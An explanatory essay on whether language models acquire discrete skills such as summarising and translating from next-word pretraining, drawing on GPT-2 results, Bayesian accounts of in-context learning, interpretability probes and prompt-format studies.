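# Whether language models learn discrete skills such as summarising and translating from pretraining

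## Next-word prediction, tasks and what would count as a discrete skill

A large language model is a neural network that developers train in stages. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, it learns only to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, most of it from the web. After pretraining, models can often translate a French sentence into English, summarise a news report, answer a question or argue a case, although nobody taught them those tasks one by one.

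Pretraining might build separate machinery for each of these tasks, so that a model has one skill for translating and another for summarising. It might instead build one general ability to continue a text in a way that fits what came before, in which case "translation" and "summarising" are names people give to some uses of that ability. There are also intermediate possibilities, where tasks share most of their machinery and differ in a few parts.

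A task here is a mapping from inputs to acceptable outputs that people have named, such as English to French translation. A skill is whatever in a model lets it perform a task or part of one, and it is discrete if a stated test can separate it from the model's other skills. Tasks and skills need not correspond to each other. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues found signs that the model often answered "who" questions by picking a name out of the document. That shortcut sometimes gives the right answer without much that a person would call comprehension.

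### What pretraining optimises

A language model reads and produces tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these predictions:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

where s₁ to sₙ are the tokens and the bar means "given". During pretraining, a program compares each prediction with the token that actually came next and computes a penalty, the loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Suppose the text runs "The best pet is a dog". If the model gave "dog" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is about 0.7 (in natural logarithms); if it gave 0.05, the loss is about 3. The training algorithm then shifts the model's weights,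 the stored numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to more text.

Nothing in this procedure refers to tasks, and a token in a French quotation counts as much as a token in a recipe. An ability to translate can still lower the loss, because some tokens are hard to predict without it. After "the French word for dog is", a model that has only learned which words commonly follow "is" will spread its probability over thousands of tokens, while a model that can translate "dog" will concentrate it on "chien".

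The next-word prediction objective does not determine how a model meets it, a point central to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025). Beckmann and Queloz interpret evidence from inside networks as showing that one model uses memorised fragments, shallow rules of thumb and more general mechanisms side by side. They argue against the view that a language model does little more than tally, at enormous scale, which words tend to follow which. If they are right, even a single task in a single model may draw on several mechanisms at once, and "the translation skill" may not refer to any one thing.

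A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further to follow instructions. It continues the text it is given. If that text is an English sentence and a request to translate it into French, the model may produce the translation, or it may produce more exercises in the same style, since a worksheet could begin the same way. Which continuation is more likely depends partly on what the writer of such a page would be trying to do. The chat assistants that most people use have had further training, including instruction tuning on requests paired with good responses, so base models give clearer evidence of what prediction alone produces.

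### Inside the network

Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers, a type of network whose components read from and write to a shared channel. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes the design. The network first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2). At this point the vector for "bank" contains no information about the surrounding words. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers (48 in the largest GPT-2), and each layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The numbers a model computes along the way are its activations. They change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

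A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, small units that work in parallel and move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head compares the current vector with the vectors at the positions available to it, gives each position a share of its attention, with the shares adding up to one, and writes a mixture of their contents, in those proportions, into the current vector. Beckmann and Queloz use the word "bank" to illustrate the effect: with "water", "mud" and "fish" nearby, attention heads can bring in the information that shifts the vector away from a financial institution and towards a riverbank. The second part of the layer, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position by itself. According to Barez and colleagues, MLPs often transform the information already there or supply stored facts. The result is a running sum:

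vector after the layer = vector before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Experiments on skills are practical because each attention head contributes its own term to the sum. A researcher can delete a head's term and see what the model can no longer do, which is a form of ablation. They can also replace the term with one from a run on another input and see how the output changes, which is called activation patching.

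### Tasks as part of the text

Before GPT-2, developers usually trained a translation system on sentences paired with their translations, and a summariser on articles paired with summaries. Each such system estimates p(output | input), the probability of an output given an input. A system that handles many tasks has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the right output for the same article could be a summary, a French translation or the answer to a question, depending on the task.

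Some earlier systems specified the task through the network's design, with separate components for each task. Radford and colleagues adopted a simpler idea from previous work, that language itself can specify the task. A training example for translation can be a single sequence: the words "translate to french", then an English text, then a French text. An example for reading comprehension can be an instruction followed by a document, a question and an answer.

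Once the task is in the text, next-token prediction includes predicting the output. The loss for a translation system is the same loss, counted only over the French tokens, so a model that made the best possible predictions for the whole sequence would also make the best possible predictions for the translation. Radford and colleagues called this setting "slightly toy" and recognised that, in practice, training may stop well short of that optimum. In their preliminary experiments, large enough models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than models with explicit supervision.

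Web pages are not neatly arranged into instruction, input and output. "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" speculated that a sufficiently large model would learn tasks from them anyway, because people demonstrate tasks in passing and a model that can follow a demonstration predicts it better. To test this, the researchers built WebText, a corpus of slightly over 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. Its pages came from links on the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three "karma", a score that depends on other users' votes. The researchers left out Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it.

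WebText contains translations that nobody wrote as training data. One passage reads: "I hate the word 'perfume,'" Burr says. "It's somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'" Another explains an old French patent notice: "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement", translated to English: "Patented without government warranty". The phrase "translated to English" states the task explicitly, and "in French" also indicates it, but as part of an ordinary sentence.

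The argument is a persuasive explanation of why translation could arise from prediction, but it does not settle whether translation is a separate skill. The expression p(output | input, task) describes a model from the outside, so it applies equally well to a network with a translation module that becomes active when the text calls for French and to one in which "translated to English" is just more context for a single general predictor.

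### What GPT-2 could do

Radford and colleagues tested both tasks with automatic scores that count overlapping words. The ROUGE score for summaries, introduced in *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004), measures how much of a human-written summary reappears in the machine's version. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with gaps. If the human sentence is "police killed the gunman", the candidate "police kill the gunman" matches three of the four words and one of the three pairs, so it scores 75 on ROUGE-1 and 33 on ROUGE-2, out of 100. The candidate "the gunman kill police" gets the same two scores. Lin pointed out that only ROUGE-L differs, at 75 for the first candidate and 50 for the second. The GPT-2 tests used a version of ROUGE that also lowers the score for surplus words.

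BLEU, the usual score for translation, measures how many of the words and short runs of words in a machine's output also appear in a human translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. If the human version is "the man can work again", the output "the man can travel again" matches on four of its five words and two of its four word pairs. A sentence can therefore earn credit even if it gets the main point wrong.

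To test summarising, the researchers gave GPT-2 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, each followed by "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", which often introduces a summary online. The model generated 100 tokens, and the researchers took the first three sentences as its summary. They repeated the test without the cue, and compared both sets of summaries with three random sentences from the article, the article's first three sentences, and summaries from systems trained to summarise.

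| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained summariser at the time | 41.22 | 18.68 | 38.34 | 32.75 |
| First three sentences of the article | 40.38 | 17.66 | 36.62 | 31.55 |
| Older trained neural summariser | 31.33 | 11.81 | 28.83 | 23.99 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 29.34 | 8.27 | 26.58 | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences | 28.78 | 8.63 | 25.52 | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without the cue | 21.58 | 4.03 | 19.47 | 15.03 |

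Adding the cue "TL;DR:" raised scores by 6.4 points on average, so a few characters of text changed what the model did with the same article. Yet the cued summaries beat random sentences by less than half a point, and scored lower than them on ROUGE-2. The output read like summaries but often confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash. One summary said a submarine could dive to 984 feet, then described it going to the bottom of the ocean. The gain from the cue is good evidence that GPT-2 had learned something about what follows "TL;DR:". The scores don't show whether it had learned to select the main points or only to return to the article's subject instead of continuing the story.

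The translation test used WMT-14, a standard set of English and French sentences. A cue alone was not enough, so the researchers put example pairs in the prompt, in the form "english sentence = french sentence", and ended with a new sentence and an equals sign. This is now called few-shot prompting, but the researchers counted it as zero-shot because the model's weights did not change. From English into French, GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU, slightly worse than replacing each word with its entry in an automatically built dictionary. From French into English, it scored 11.5, which beat several earlier systems that had learned without paired sentences, but the best system of that kind had already reached 33.5.

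These translations are poor. One French sentence in the test says that a free hernia operation would let a man work again. GPT-2's English version refers to an "operation gratuity" that "would not allow him to travel". The model seems to have guessed from spelling, turning "gratuite" (free) into "gratuity" and "travailler" (to work) into "travel". When translating the same news item into French, it repeats a garbled phrase about a hernia and leaves out that the man could work again.

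GPT-2's developers were surprised that it could translate at all, because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from WebText. A language detector found 10 megabytes of French in the corpus, about one part in 4,000 and some 500 times less than earlier projects had commonly used to learn translation without paired sentences. GPT-2 scored higher translating into English than into French, which Radford and colleagues attributed to its very strong command of English. So its BLEU score into English partly measured an ability to write plausible English sentences, which GPT-2 also used for summaries, stories and everything else it wrote.

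Radford and colleagues described GPT-2's summarising as rudimentary and its abilities without task-specific training as far from usable in practice. OpenAI nonetheless predicted in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced the model, that scores would rise with more computing power and data, reasoning that these tasks are a subset of language modelling. Scores did rise, and leading models in late 2026 translate between widely used languages and summarise long documents well enough that people routinely rely on them for both.

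### Four tests of a discrete skill

Better scores do not show how a model is organised, and researchers must define "discrete" before any experiment can test whether a model's skills are discrete. They have four kinds of evidence, and each supplies a test.

- Does the skill depend on its own kind of training text? A researcher can remove one class of documents, train the model again and compare. For translation the obvious candidate is parallel text, which gives the same content in two languages, aligned passage by passage.
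- Does the skill appear at its own time? Developers can save copies of a model at intervals during pretraining and test each one, to see whether translation arrives at a different point from summarising or from general fluency.
- Does the skill have its own parts in the network? Here the evidence comes from ablating or patching attention heads and other components.
- Does the skill vary independently of other abilities across models? If translation and summarising are separate, some models should be good at one and mediocre at the other, beyond what their overall quality would predict.

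All four depend on a comparison. If deleting an attention head ruins a model's translations but also ruins its summaries and its grammar, then translation needs that head, but the head is part of the general machinery and isn't specific to translation. Similarly, when documents are removed from the training data, translation has to suffer more than other abilities do, and more than it would if an equal amount of unrelated text were removed.

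These tests examine different things (training text, timing, parts and performance), so a skill can pass one and fail another. A model might need parallel text to learn which French words correspond to which English ones. However it stores those pairings, it might translate using the same attention heads that carry a name from an article into a summary. Removing the parallel text from training would then hurt only translation, while removing the heads would hurt both tasks. Summarising could show the reverse pattern. Headlines, abstracts and plot synopses all condense longer texts, so a model trained without one of these might still develop components used only for condensing.

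The timing of a jump in a score can also mislead. To translate French into English on request, a model has to understand the French, write the English and recognise that the text calls for a translation. If the first two abilities develop early and the third develops late, the translation score will jump late in training. The jump would be real, but it would reflect only the arrival of the third ability, which might serve many other tasks as well.

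Comparing performance across models has a different weakness, which GPT-2 illustrates. Radford and colleagues trained four versions, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the individual weights), and performance improved with size across tasks. Translation and summarising would appear tightly linked in a comparison of the four, even if each had its own mechanism, because a larger network has more room for both. Only models that differ in something other than size and amount of training could show whether the two skills are separate.

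Searching for the parts behind a skill is difficult because a network may do the same job in more than one way. Barez and colleagues warn that an experiment can identify one component that contributes to a behaviour and miss others that also contribute. Deleting an attention head may therefore do little damage because other components make up for it, so a small effect would not show that the head had no role. Similarly, if adding a vector to the activations makes a model translate, the vector is sufficient to start translation in that setting, but the model may normally start it in another way.

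The answer may also depend on how broadly a skill is defined. "Translation" covers thousands of language pairs, each in two directions, and GPT-2's BLEU score was more than twice as high from French to English as from English to French. A model could have no single part for translation and still have distinct parts for recognising French, matching words across languages and choosing the output language. Each of those parts could pass all four tests even if translation as a whole failed them.

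## How predicting text can lead a model to represent a writer's purpose

A writer's purpose shapes the words they choose. A journalist summarising a court ruling and a clerk translating it start from the same document but produce very different text. A model can better predict the next word of either text if it can infer the writer's purpose from the words so far. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that language models do this to a limited extent. If so, a model could learn to represent purposes such as summarising without anyone labelling them.

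### From writers' goals to predictions

Andreas begins with how a corpus comes into existence, using a standard philosophical model of action. A writer has beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be. These lead to a communicative intention, or purpose, such as persuading a reader not to buy a phone, and the purpose leads to words:

beliefs and desires → purpose → text

A pretraining corpus contains only the text people wrote. It is full of contradictions because its writers disagree with each other, but individual documents are mostly coherent, since each usually comes from one person with one aim. If a document begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", the average opinion on the web is a poor guide to the next words, because few people believe this. To predict them well, a model needs some idea of what else a person who believes it would believe.

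Andreas claims that models, while predicting the next word, sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the context, and that these representations influence the model's output as a writer's state of mind influences the writer's words. Andreas does not claim that the model itself has a settled view or aim. A person usually has a purpose before starting to write, whereas a model starts without one and narrows the possibilities as each new token makes some kinds of author more likely than others.

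### Experiments behind the argument

Andreas showed how this could work with a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author. One type believes a set of statements A, another believes a set B, and the third believes both. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, every article by a single author, and trained a small LSTM to predict them. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text in order and carries a running state forward. The training data didn't label who wrote each article. Even so, a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, could identify the type of author from the network's state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When the network's starting state was set to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time, compared with 31% when it generated articles freely.

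The toy experiment shows that prediction can be enough to learn a hidden fact about authors, but the task is easy because there is little else to learn. For real text, Andreas relied on earlier experiments. In 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled the tone of the reviews the network generated. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) found that transformers reading laboratory instructions and text adventures tracked the state of objects. After they edited the representation of a beaker to make it empty, the model never generated an instruction to pour it out.

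The evidence that models represent a writer's goals is weaker. TruthfulQA is a set of questions whose most common answers online are wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully. A prompt attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one filled with conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%, though neither contained the facts needed. The model may have inferred what the supposed author wanted, or it may have matched the style of reliable or unreliable pages. The experiment did not include any analysis of the network's internals that could show which. None of these experiments involved translating or summarising.

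### Purpose as a hidden variable

The same idea can be written as a latent-variable model, meaning one that includes a quantity nobody observes directly. Let z be the writer's purpose:

p(next | context) = Σ p(next | context, z) × p(z | context)

where the sum runs over all possible purposes. The second factor is how probable each purpose is given the text so far. The first is how probable the next token is if that purpose is the right one. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) labels these two jobs "infer latent" and "condition on the latent".

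Suppose a model has just read a news article, and the writer's next purpose can only be to continue the story, summarise it or translate it. The next characters are "TL;DR:". Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier probability of each purpose by the chance that a writer with that purpose would write "TL;DR:", then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

| Purpose | Weight before the cue | Chance of writing "TL;DR:" | Product | Weight after the cue |
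|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.08 |
| Summarise | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.91 |
| Translate | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.000005 | 0.005 |

In this example, a writer who is summarising writes "TL;DR:" only 2% of the time, but that is 200 times as often as other writers do, so seeing it raises the probability that the writer is summarising from 0.05 to 0.91. This changes the prediction for the next token. If the article's main subject has a 0.3 chance of coming next in a summary and a 0.02 chance otherwise, its overall probability rises from 0.034 before "TL;DR:" to about 0.28 after it.

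The cue works because people write "TL;DR:" far more often before a summary than when continuing a story. If people continuing a story wrote it ten times as often, the weight on summarising would reach only about 0.53. The cue improved GPT-2's summaries without making them good, possibly because a model can predict with near certainty that a summary comes next and still write a bad one.

Like p(output | input, task), this formula describes only a model's predictions, so a network could make the same predictions without representing z internally.

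### Learning from examples as inference

Examples in a prompt can play the same role as a cue. In-context learning means performing a task from such examples without changing the model's weights. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that it consists of inferring a hidden variable, which they called a concept. A concept is broader than a purpose because it covers whatever gives a document its long-range structure, such as the usual order of facts in a biography.

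In their model of pretraining, each document has one concept, which sets the probabilities of moving between hidden states that in turn produce the tokens. Statisticians call this a hidden Markov model. To predict such documents well, a network has to infer the concept from the earlier sentences. A prompt with several examples of one task gives it the same kind of evidence. After n examples, the weight on a wrong concept, relative to the right one, changes by a factor of roughly

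exp(n × r)

where r is the average difference per example between the log-probability of the example under the wrong concept and under the right one. If each example is half as likely under the wrong concept, ten examples cut its relative weight about a thousandfold.

However, prompts differ from ordinary documents. A biography might go from "Albert Einstein was German" to his occupation, while a prompt about nationalities jumps to "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian". These jumps are improbable under every concept and could mislead the model. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's top answer still becomes the best possible one as examples accumulate, provided each example supplies more evidence about the concept than the jumps can obscure. If some concepts are too similar to meet this condition, the remaining error shrinks as the examples get longer. The proof assumes that the model has learned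 the corpus's probabilities perfectly and that the corpus contains the prompt's concept.

To test the idea, researchers generated a corpus of 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from five concepts. Transformers and LSTMs trained on it became more accurate when their prompts contained more and longer examples. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and the smallest vocabulary, a 4-layer transformer was right 60% of the time, a 16-layer transformer 85% and an LSTM 96%. When the researchers trained a transformer on documents from a single concept, extra examples no longer helped. Training on random transitions between tokens also prevented in-context learning, so exposure to every possible pair of tokens was not enough to produce it. These results support the view that a model learns to use examples because its training documents differ in ways it has to infer.

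The transformers also failed on prompts from concepts absent from the corpus, so the examples in this experiment selected a task the transformers already knew rather than teaching them a new one. This resembles choosing from a set of discrete skills. But the researchers built the corpus from five separate concepts, so the experiment cannot show that ordinary text produces a similar set.

### Evidence against the Bayesian account

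Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that a model can go beyond the tasks in its training data. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers that determined how inputs related to an output, and the model had to predict outputs from up to 16 noisy examples. When training covered no more than about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like a Bayesian predictor that considered only those tasks, and it did badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved away from that predictor. Beyond a threshold of roughly 16,000 to 33,000 tasks, further training brought it closer to the best method for any task of this kind, even though considering only the training tasks would have given a lower training loss.

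This is a serious problem for the idea that examples select from a fixed list of learned tasks. It is less serious for the broader idea of Bayesian inference, because the method the model approached is also Bayesian, with every possible task as a candidate. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) accounts for both patterns by treating a model as a weighted mixture of a predictor that memorises the training tasks and one that generalises. During training, the balance between them depends on how well each predicts and how complex it is.

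A different objection is that the order of examples can affect a language model's answers. A Bayesian predictor gives the same answer for any order if the order carries no information, but Xie and colleagues found that reordering four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement. Suppose a model has seen results for 50 patients in a drug trial. If it invents results for more patients and then predicts the next one, its prediction should stay the same on average, since the invented patients add no information. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this requirement in some simple synthetic tests, particularly when they generated long runs of data.

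These models therefore can't be doing exact Bayesian inference, but they could still approximate it closely. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse the predictions of two Qwen2.5 models were than ideal Bayesian ones. After 256 random zeros and ones, and with a small smoothing adjustment, the gap was 0.020 bits per prediction for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that the probabilities models state in words generally break Bayes' rule, but that models do far better when they can reason at length and run code.

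Overall, the evidence favours a modest version of the account, in which models use context to narrow down what kind of text they are processing, often weighting the possibilities roughly in line with Bayes' rule. It does not favour the view that a prompt selects one item from a stored list.

### Whether all such skills are one operation

Arguably, skills such as summarising and translating are really the same skill. Most text allows many reasonable next words, but a source text tightly constrains its translation, just as "the French word for dog is" constrains the next word to "chien". The reduction in loss adds up over a sentence. If using the French source raises the average probability of each correct English token from 0.05 to 0.5, the loss on a 20-token translation falls from about 60 to about 14.

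Similarly, a question constrains its answer, an article constrains its summary, and a comment in a program constrains the code below it. In each case the model turns information from one form into another, which is translation in a broad sense. These tasks are also easier to learn than a new kind of text would be, because the model can already write both forms and only has to connect them. On this view, a model has one general ability, which is to find the relevant earlier text and express it in the form the context calls for.

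The argument is convincing about why pretraining rewards these tasks, but less so about how models perform them. The answer to "What is the capital of France?" has to come from facts stored in the weights, since the question does not contain it. Summaries are also much less constrained than translations, because two good summaries of an article can select different points, while two good translations of a sentence have to say nearly the same thing. A model may still use different parts of the network for tasks that lower the loss for the same reason.

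The two factors in the formula make the disagreement more precise. Translating and summarising might use the same mechanism to infer the purpose from the context but differ in how the model then carries out that purpose, since only translation requires matching words across languages.

The purpose could also vary continuously instead of being one of a few separate options. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula to a model reading stories. After each sentence, they asked it to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was, among other emotions. The ratings moved through a space with only a few dimensions, where related emotions lay close together. The distances between emotions in this space had a correlation of 0.92 with those in the model's activations. If purposes have a similar layout, summarising and translating could be regions of a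 continuous space, with a short French abstract of an English paper somewhere between them. The study covered emotions and genres, so it didn't test this.

### Whether text alone can convey purpose

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to communicate, and understanding as recovering the intention from the expression. These intentions are about things outside language. A text corpus contains only the expressions, so a model trained on it lacks one side of the relation it would need to learn.

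Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two stranded English speakers. It knows no English but is very good at spotting patterns, and eventually it cuts the cable and replies in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, and when the other person describes a new coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because similar messages received that reply before. But when she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it fails because it has no way to connect the words with bears or sticks. Today's chat assistants can give sensible advice about bears, but they are not a clean test of the claim, because their training goes beyond predicting text.

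A learner can infer a hidden cause if that cause leaves enough traces in its effects. Andreas compares purposes to grammar, which models also learn to represent without labels. The toy encyclopedia demonstrates this directly, since its text never mentioned who the authors were. Jiang (2023), in *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, argues more generally that people produce language to communicate, so text is strongly associated with meaning and its patterns carry information about that meaning.

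This reply is limited, because the toy network learned to tell authors apart but not what their statements refer to. Bender and Koller can accept that a network learns to tell authors apart, since they wrote that what the octopus learns reflects the speakers' intentions. Their objection remains strong for purposes that depend on the physical world, like getting help with a bear. It is much weaker for translating and summarising, which relate one text to another, because a corpus can contain both texts.

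Bender and Koller accepted that the cue "tl;dr", together with its similarity to phrases such as "in summary", might be enough to produce a successful summariser, but left open whether such a system would understand what it summarised. They also said that their conclusion would be in doubt if systems trained on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as systems trained on paired translations, unless accurate translation does not require understanding.

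### Representing a purpose, acting on it and having it

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims. A model represents a purpose if its activations contain information about that purpose. It acts as if it had the purpose if its output is what someone with that purpose would write. To have the purpose, it would at least need to keep pursuing the same goal when the context changes and adjust its methods to reach it.

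There is good recent evidence that models represent a writer's purpose, at least when the purpose is simple. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) used messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The final sentences were identical, and only an opening clause revealed which the sender wanted. In base models from the Qwen and Llama families, a probe identified the purpose with 99% accuracy, even when the opening was worded differently from the probe's training examples. A classifier that used only the words did no better than chance. Since these were base models, the information was present before any instruction tuning. In a harder test on instruction-tuned models, the opening only hinted at the purpose, for example by mentioning a birthday present or a portfolio, and probes still reached 87 to 95%. The words alone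 gave 65% accuracy on this test, so vocabulary may explain part of the probes' success.

A model could represent a writer's purpose without acting on it. The instruction-tuned version of the small Qwen model offered unwanted feedback on about a third of the messages whose senders wanted recognition, even though a probe could read their purpose perfectly. Kwon then added a vector to the activations, which raised the share of appropriate replies from 65% to 98%. In two Qwen models, however, the vector also cut feedback that senders had asked for, from about 80% of replies to about 10%. Probes could also distinguish wanting sympathy from wanting a solution, but steering worked no better for this pair than adding random vectors. There is therefore evidence that a representation of purpose controls the output, but only for some purposes.

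Other researchers have looked for signs of what a model is about to do. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) count a model as planning a paragraph, or a unit of text at another scale, if its activations contain information about the content of that unit before the model generates it. From small models they recovered about as much information as five or more tokens of the coming text would provide. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that reasoning models can encode a decision, such as whether to use a tool, before their visible reasoning begins. GoalScope, an online demonstration, gets a model to describe its immediate goals from its activations before it carries them out. This is weak evidence so far, because the demonstration gives no accuracy figures and a fluent description could be a plausible guess from the context.

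A model's activations can contain information about more than its next step, but this information fades quickly for later steps. In a navigation task with four possible moves, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that probes on GPT-OSS-20B predicted the next move 66% of the time, against 25% by chance. They predicted all of the next five moves only 7% of the time, against about 0.1% by chance. This is evidence of a rough plan within one task, but it doesn't show that the model has a lasting goal.

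There is little reason to think that a base model has the purposes it represents. Replacing "TL;DR:" with "In French:" makes the same network, with the same weights, translate instead of summarise. Andreas drew the same distinction with the toy encyclopedia, where the network could write like an A-type author when set up to do so but was not one itself. A model can therefore be skilled at summarising without wanting to summarise. It needs some way to detect that a summary is called for and some way to produce one.

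## How a prompt calls up a task

To get a base model to translate, a user has to write the opening of a document that would naturally continue with a translation, because the model has no list of tasks to choose from. In the Bayesian account, a good prompt leaves little probability for any other kind of continuation.

There are four main ways to do this. A user can copy a format that precedes such text on the web, write an instruction, or give a few worked examples and leave the last one unfinished. A program can also search for a prompt that scores well on sample data. Researchers call a prompt with no worked examples zero-shot and one with a handful of them few-shot. These are typical prompts of the kinds people write by hand:

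| Kind of prompt | Translation | Summarising |
|---|---|---|
| Format | "French: Le chien dort. English:" | The article, then "TL;DR:" |
| Instruction | "Translate this French sentence into English: Le chien dort." | "Summarise this article in one sentence:", then the article |
| Examples | "Il pleut = It is raining. J'ai faim = I am hungry. Le chien dort =" | Two articles, each followed by "Summary:" and a summary, then a third article and "Summary:" |

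Instructions often fail with a base model because many kinds of document can begin with an instruction. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) gave OpenAI's model GPT-3 the words "Translate French to English:" and a French sentence. When GPT-3 failed, it most often wrote another French sentence. It also sometimes produced blanks or underscores, as if for a student to fill in. Quotation marks around the French helped, but a French passage can contain quotations of its own. Prompts worked better when hardly anything except a translation would make sense next. One of theirs presents a French phrase and then continues: "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:".

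A request to summarise can go wrong in the same way. If the prompt ends with the article, the most likely continuation may be another paragraph of the article rather than a summary, so a cue after the article is probably safer than an instruction before it.

A program can also search for prompts that are not made of words. In prefix-tuning, the program adjusts a series of vectors that the model processes as if they came from earlier text, while the model's weights stay fixed. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) reports that summaries improved as the prefix grew to 200 positions, but descriptions of data tables improved only up to 10. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) used the Bayesian account to work out which tasks a prompt can bring out of a model, and concluded that some tasks require changes to the weights even when the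 prompt is ideal.

### Translating with and without examples

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, scored higher on many tasks when its prompt contained more examples. Reynolds and McDonell suggested that the examples mainly help the model locate a task it has already learned. For translation, they doubted the common interpretation that GPT-3 learned the task from the examples, since a few sentence pairs cannot teach anyone French vocabulary and grammar.

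They tested this on the French-to-English sentences of WMT-14, the test set used for GPT-2. They compared OpenAI's original prompt format with a "simple colon" format, which labels the two sentences "French:" and "English:", and with the "masterful translator" prompt. These are the BLEU scores for Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models:

| Prompt | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
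| OpenAI's format | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 32.9 | not tested | not tested |

Changing the format added 14.6 points without any examples, more than ten examples added in OpenAI's format, so the knowledge of French must already have been in the weights. With the colon format, ten examples made almost no difference and a single example lowered the score. Reynolds and McDonell found that the model treated the single example as part of a continuing story, so content from the example appeared in the translation.

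This is strong evidence that the original zero-shot score underestimated GPT-3, but weaker evidence that examples only locate a task. OpenAI had reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples for the model that Reynolds and McDonell took to be Curie. That was higher than any score in their own tests, and they could not repeat the 64-example test because of limits on OpenAI's service. Their scores in OpenAI's format were also lower than OpenAI's, and they were unsure why. OpenAI had not said how large Curie was, so the two sets of scores may come from different models. They also tested only one language pair.

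### Recognising a task or learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two ways in which examples can help. In task recognition, the examples indicate which familiar task to perform. In task learning, the model picks up a new mapping from inputs to answers. If a model is only recognising the task, it does not matter which answer goes with which input:

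p(answer | new input, example pairs) = p(answer | new input, example inputs, example answers)

The right-hand side contains the same inputs and answers as the left, but does not show which answer belongs to which input. Film reviews alongside the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest that the task is to judge sentiment, even if every review has the wrong label.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, had already run the experiment that this equation suggests. They gave models 16 examples of a task and replaced the correct answers with ones drawn at random from the same set of possible answers. They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 datasets, all classification or multiple choice. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

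Random labels are sometimes right by chance, so the researchers also tried examples whose labels were all wrong. In three of the four combinations of model and task type they tested, these prompts kept at least 92% of the improvement that correct examples gave over no examples. Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when models had to produce the label. The models therefore used the examples mostly as information about the kind of input, the possible answers and the format.

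Correct labels may matter more than the experiment suggests. On many of the classification datasets, several of the models did no better than guessing even with correct labels, so random labels could hardly lower their accuracy.

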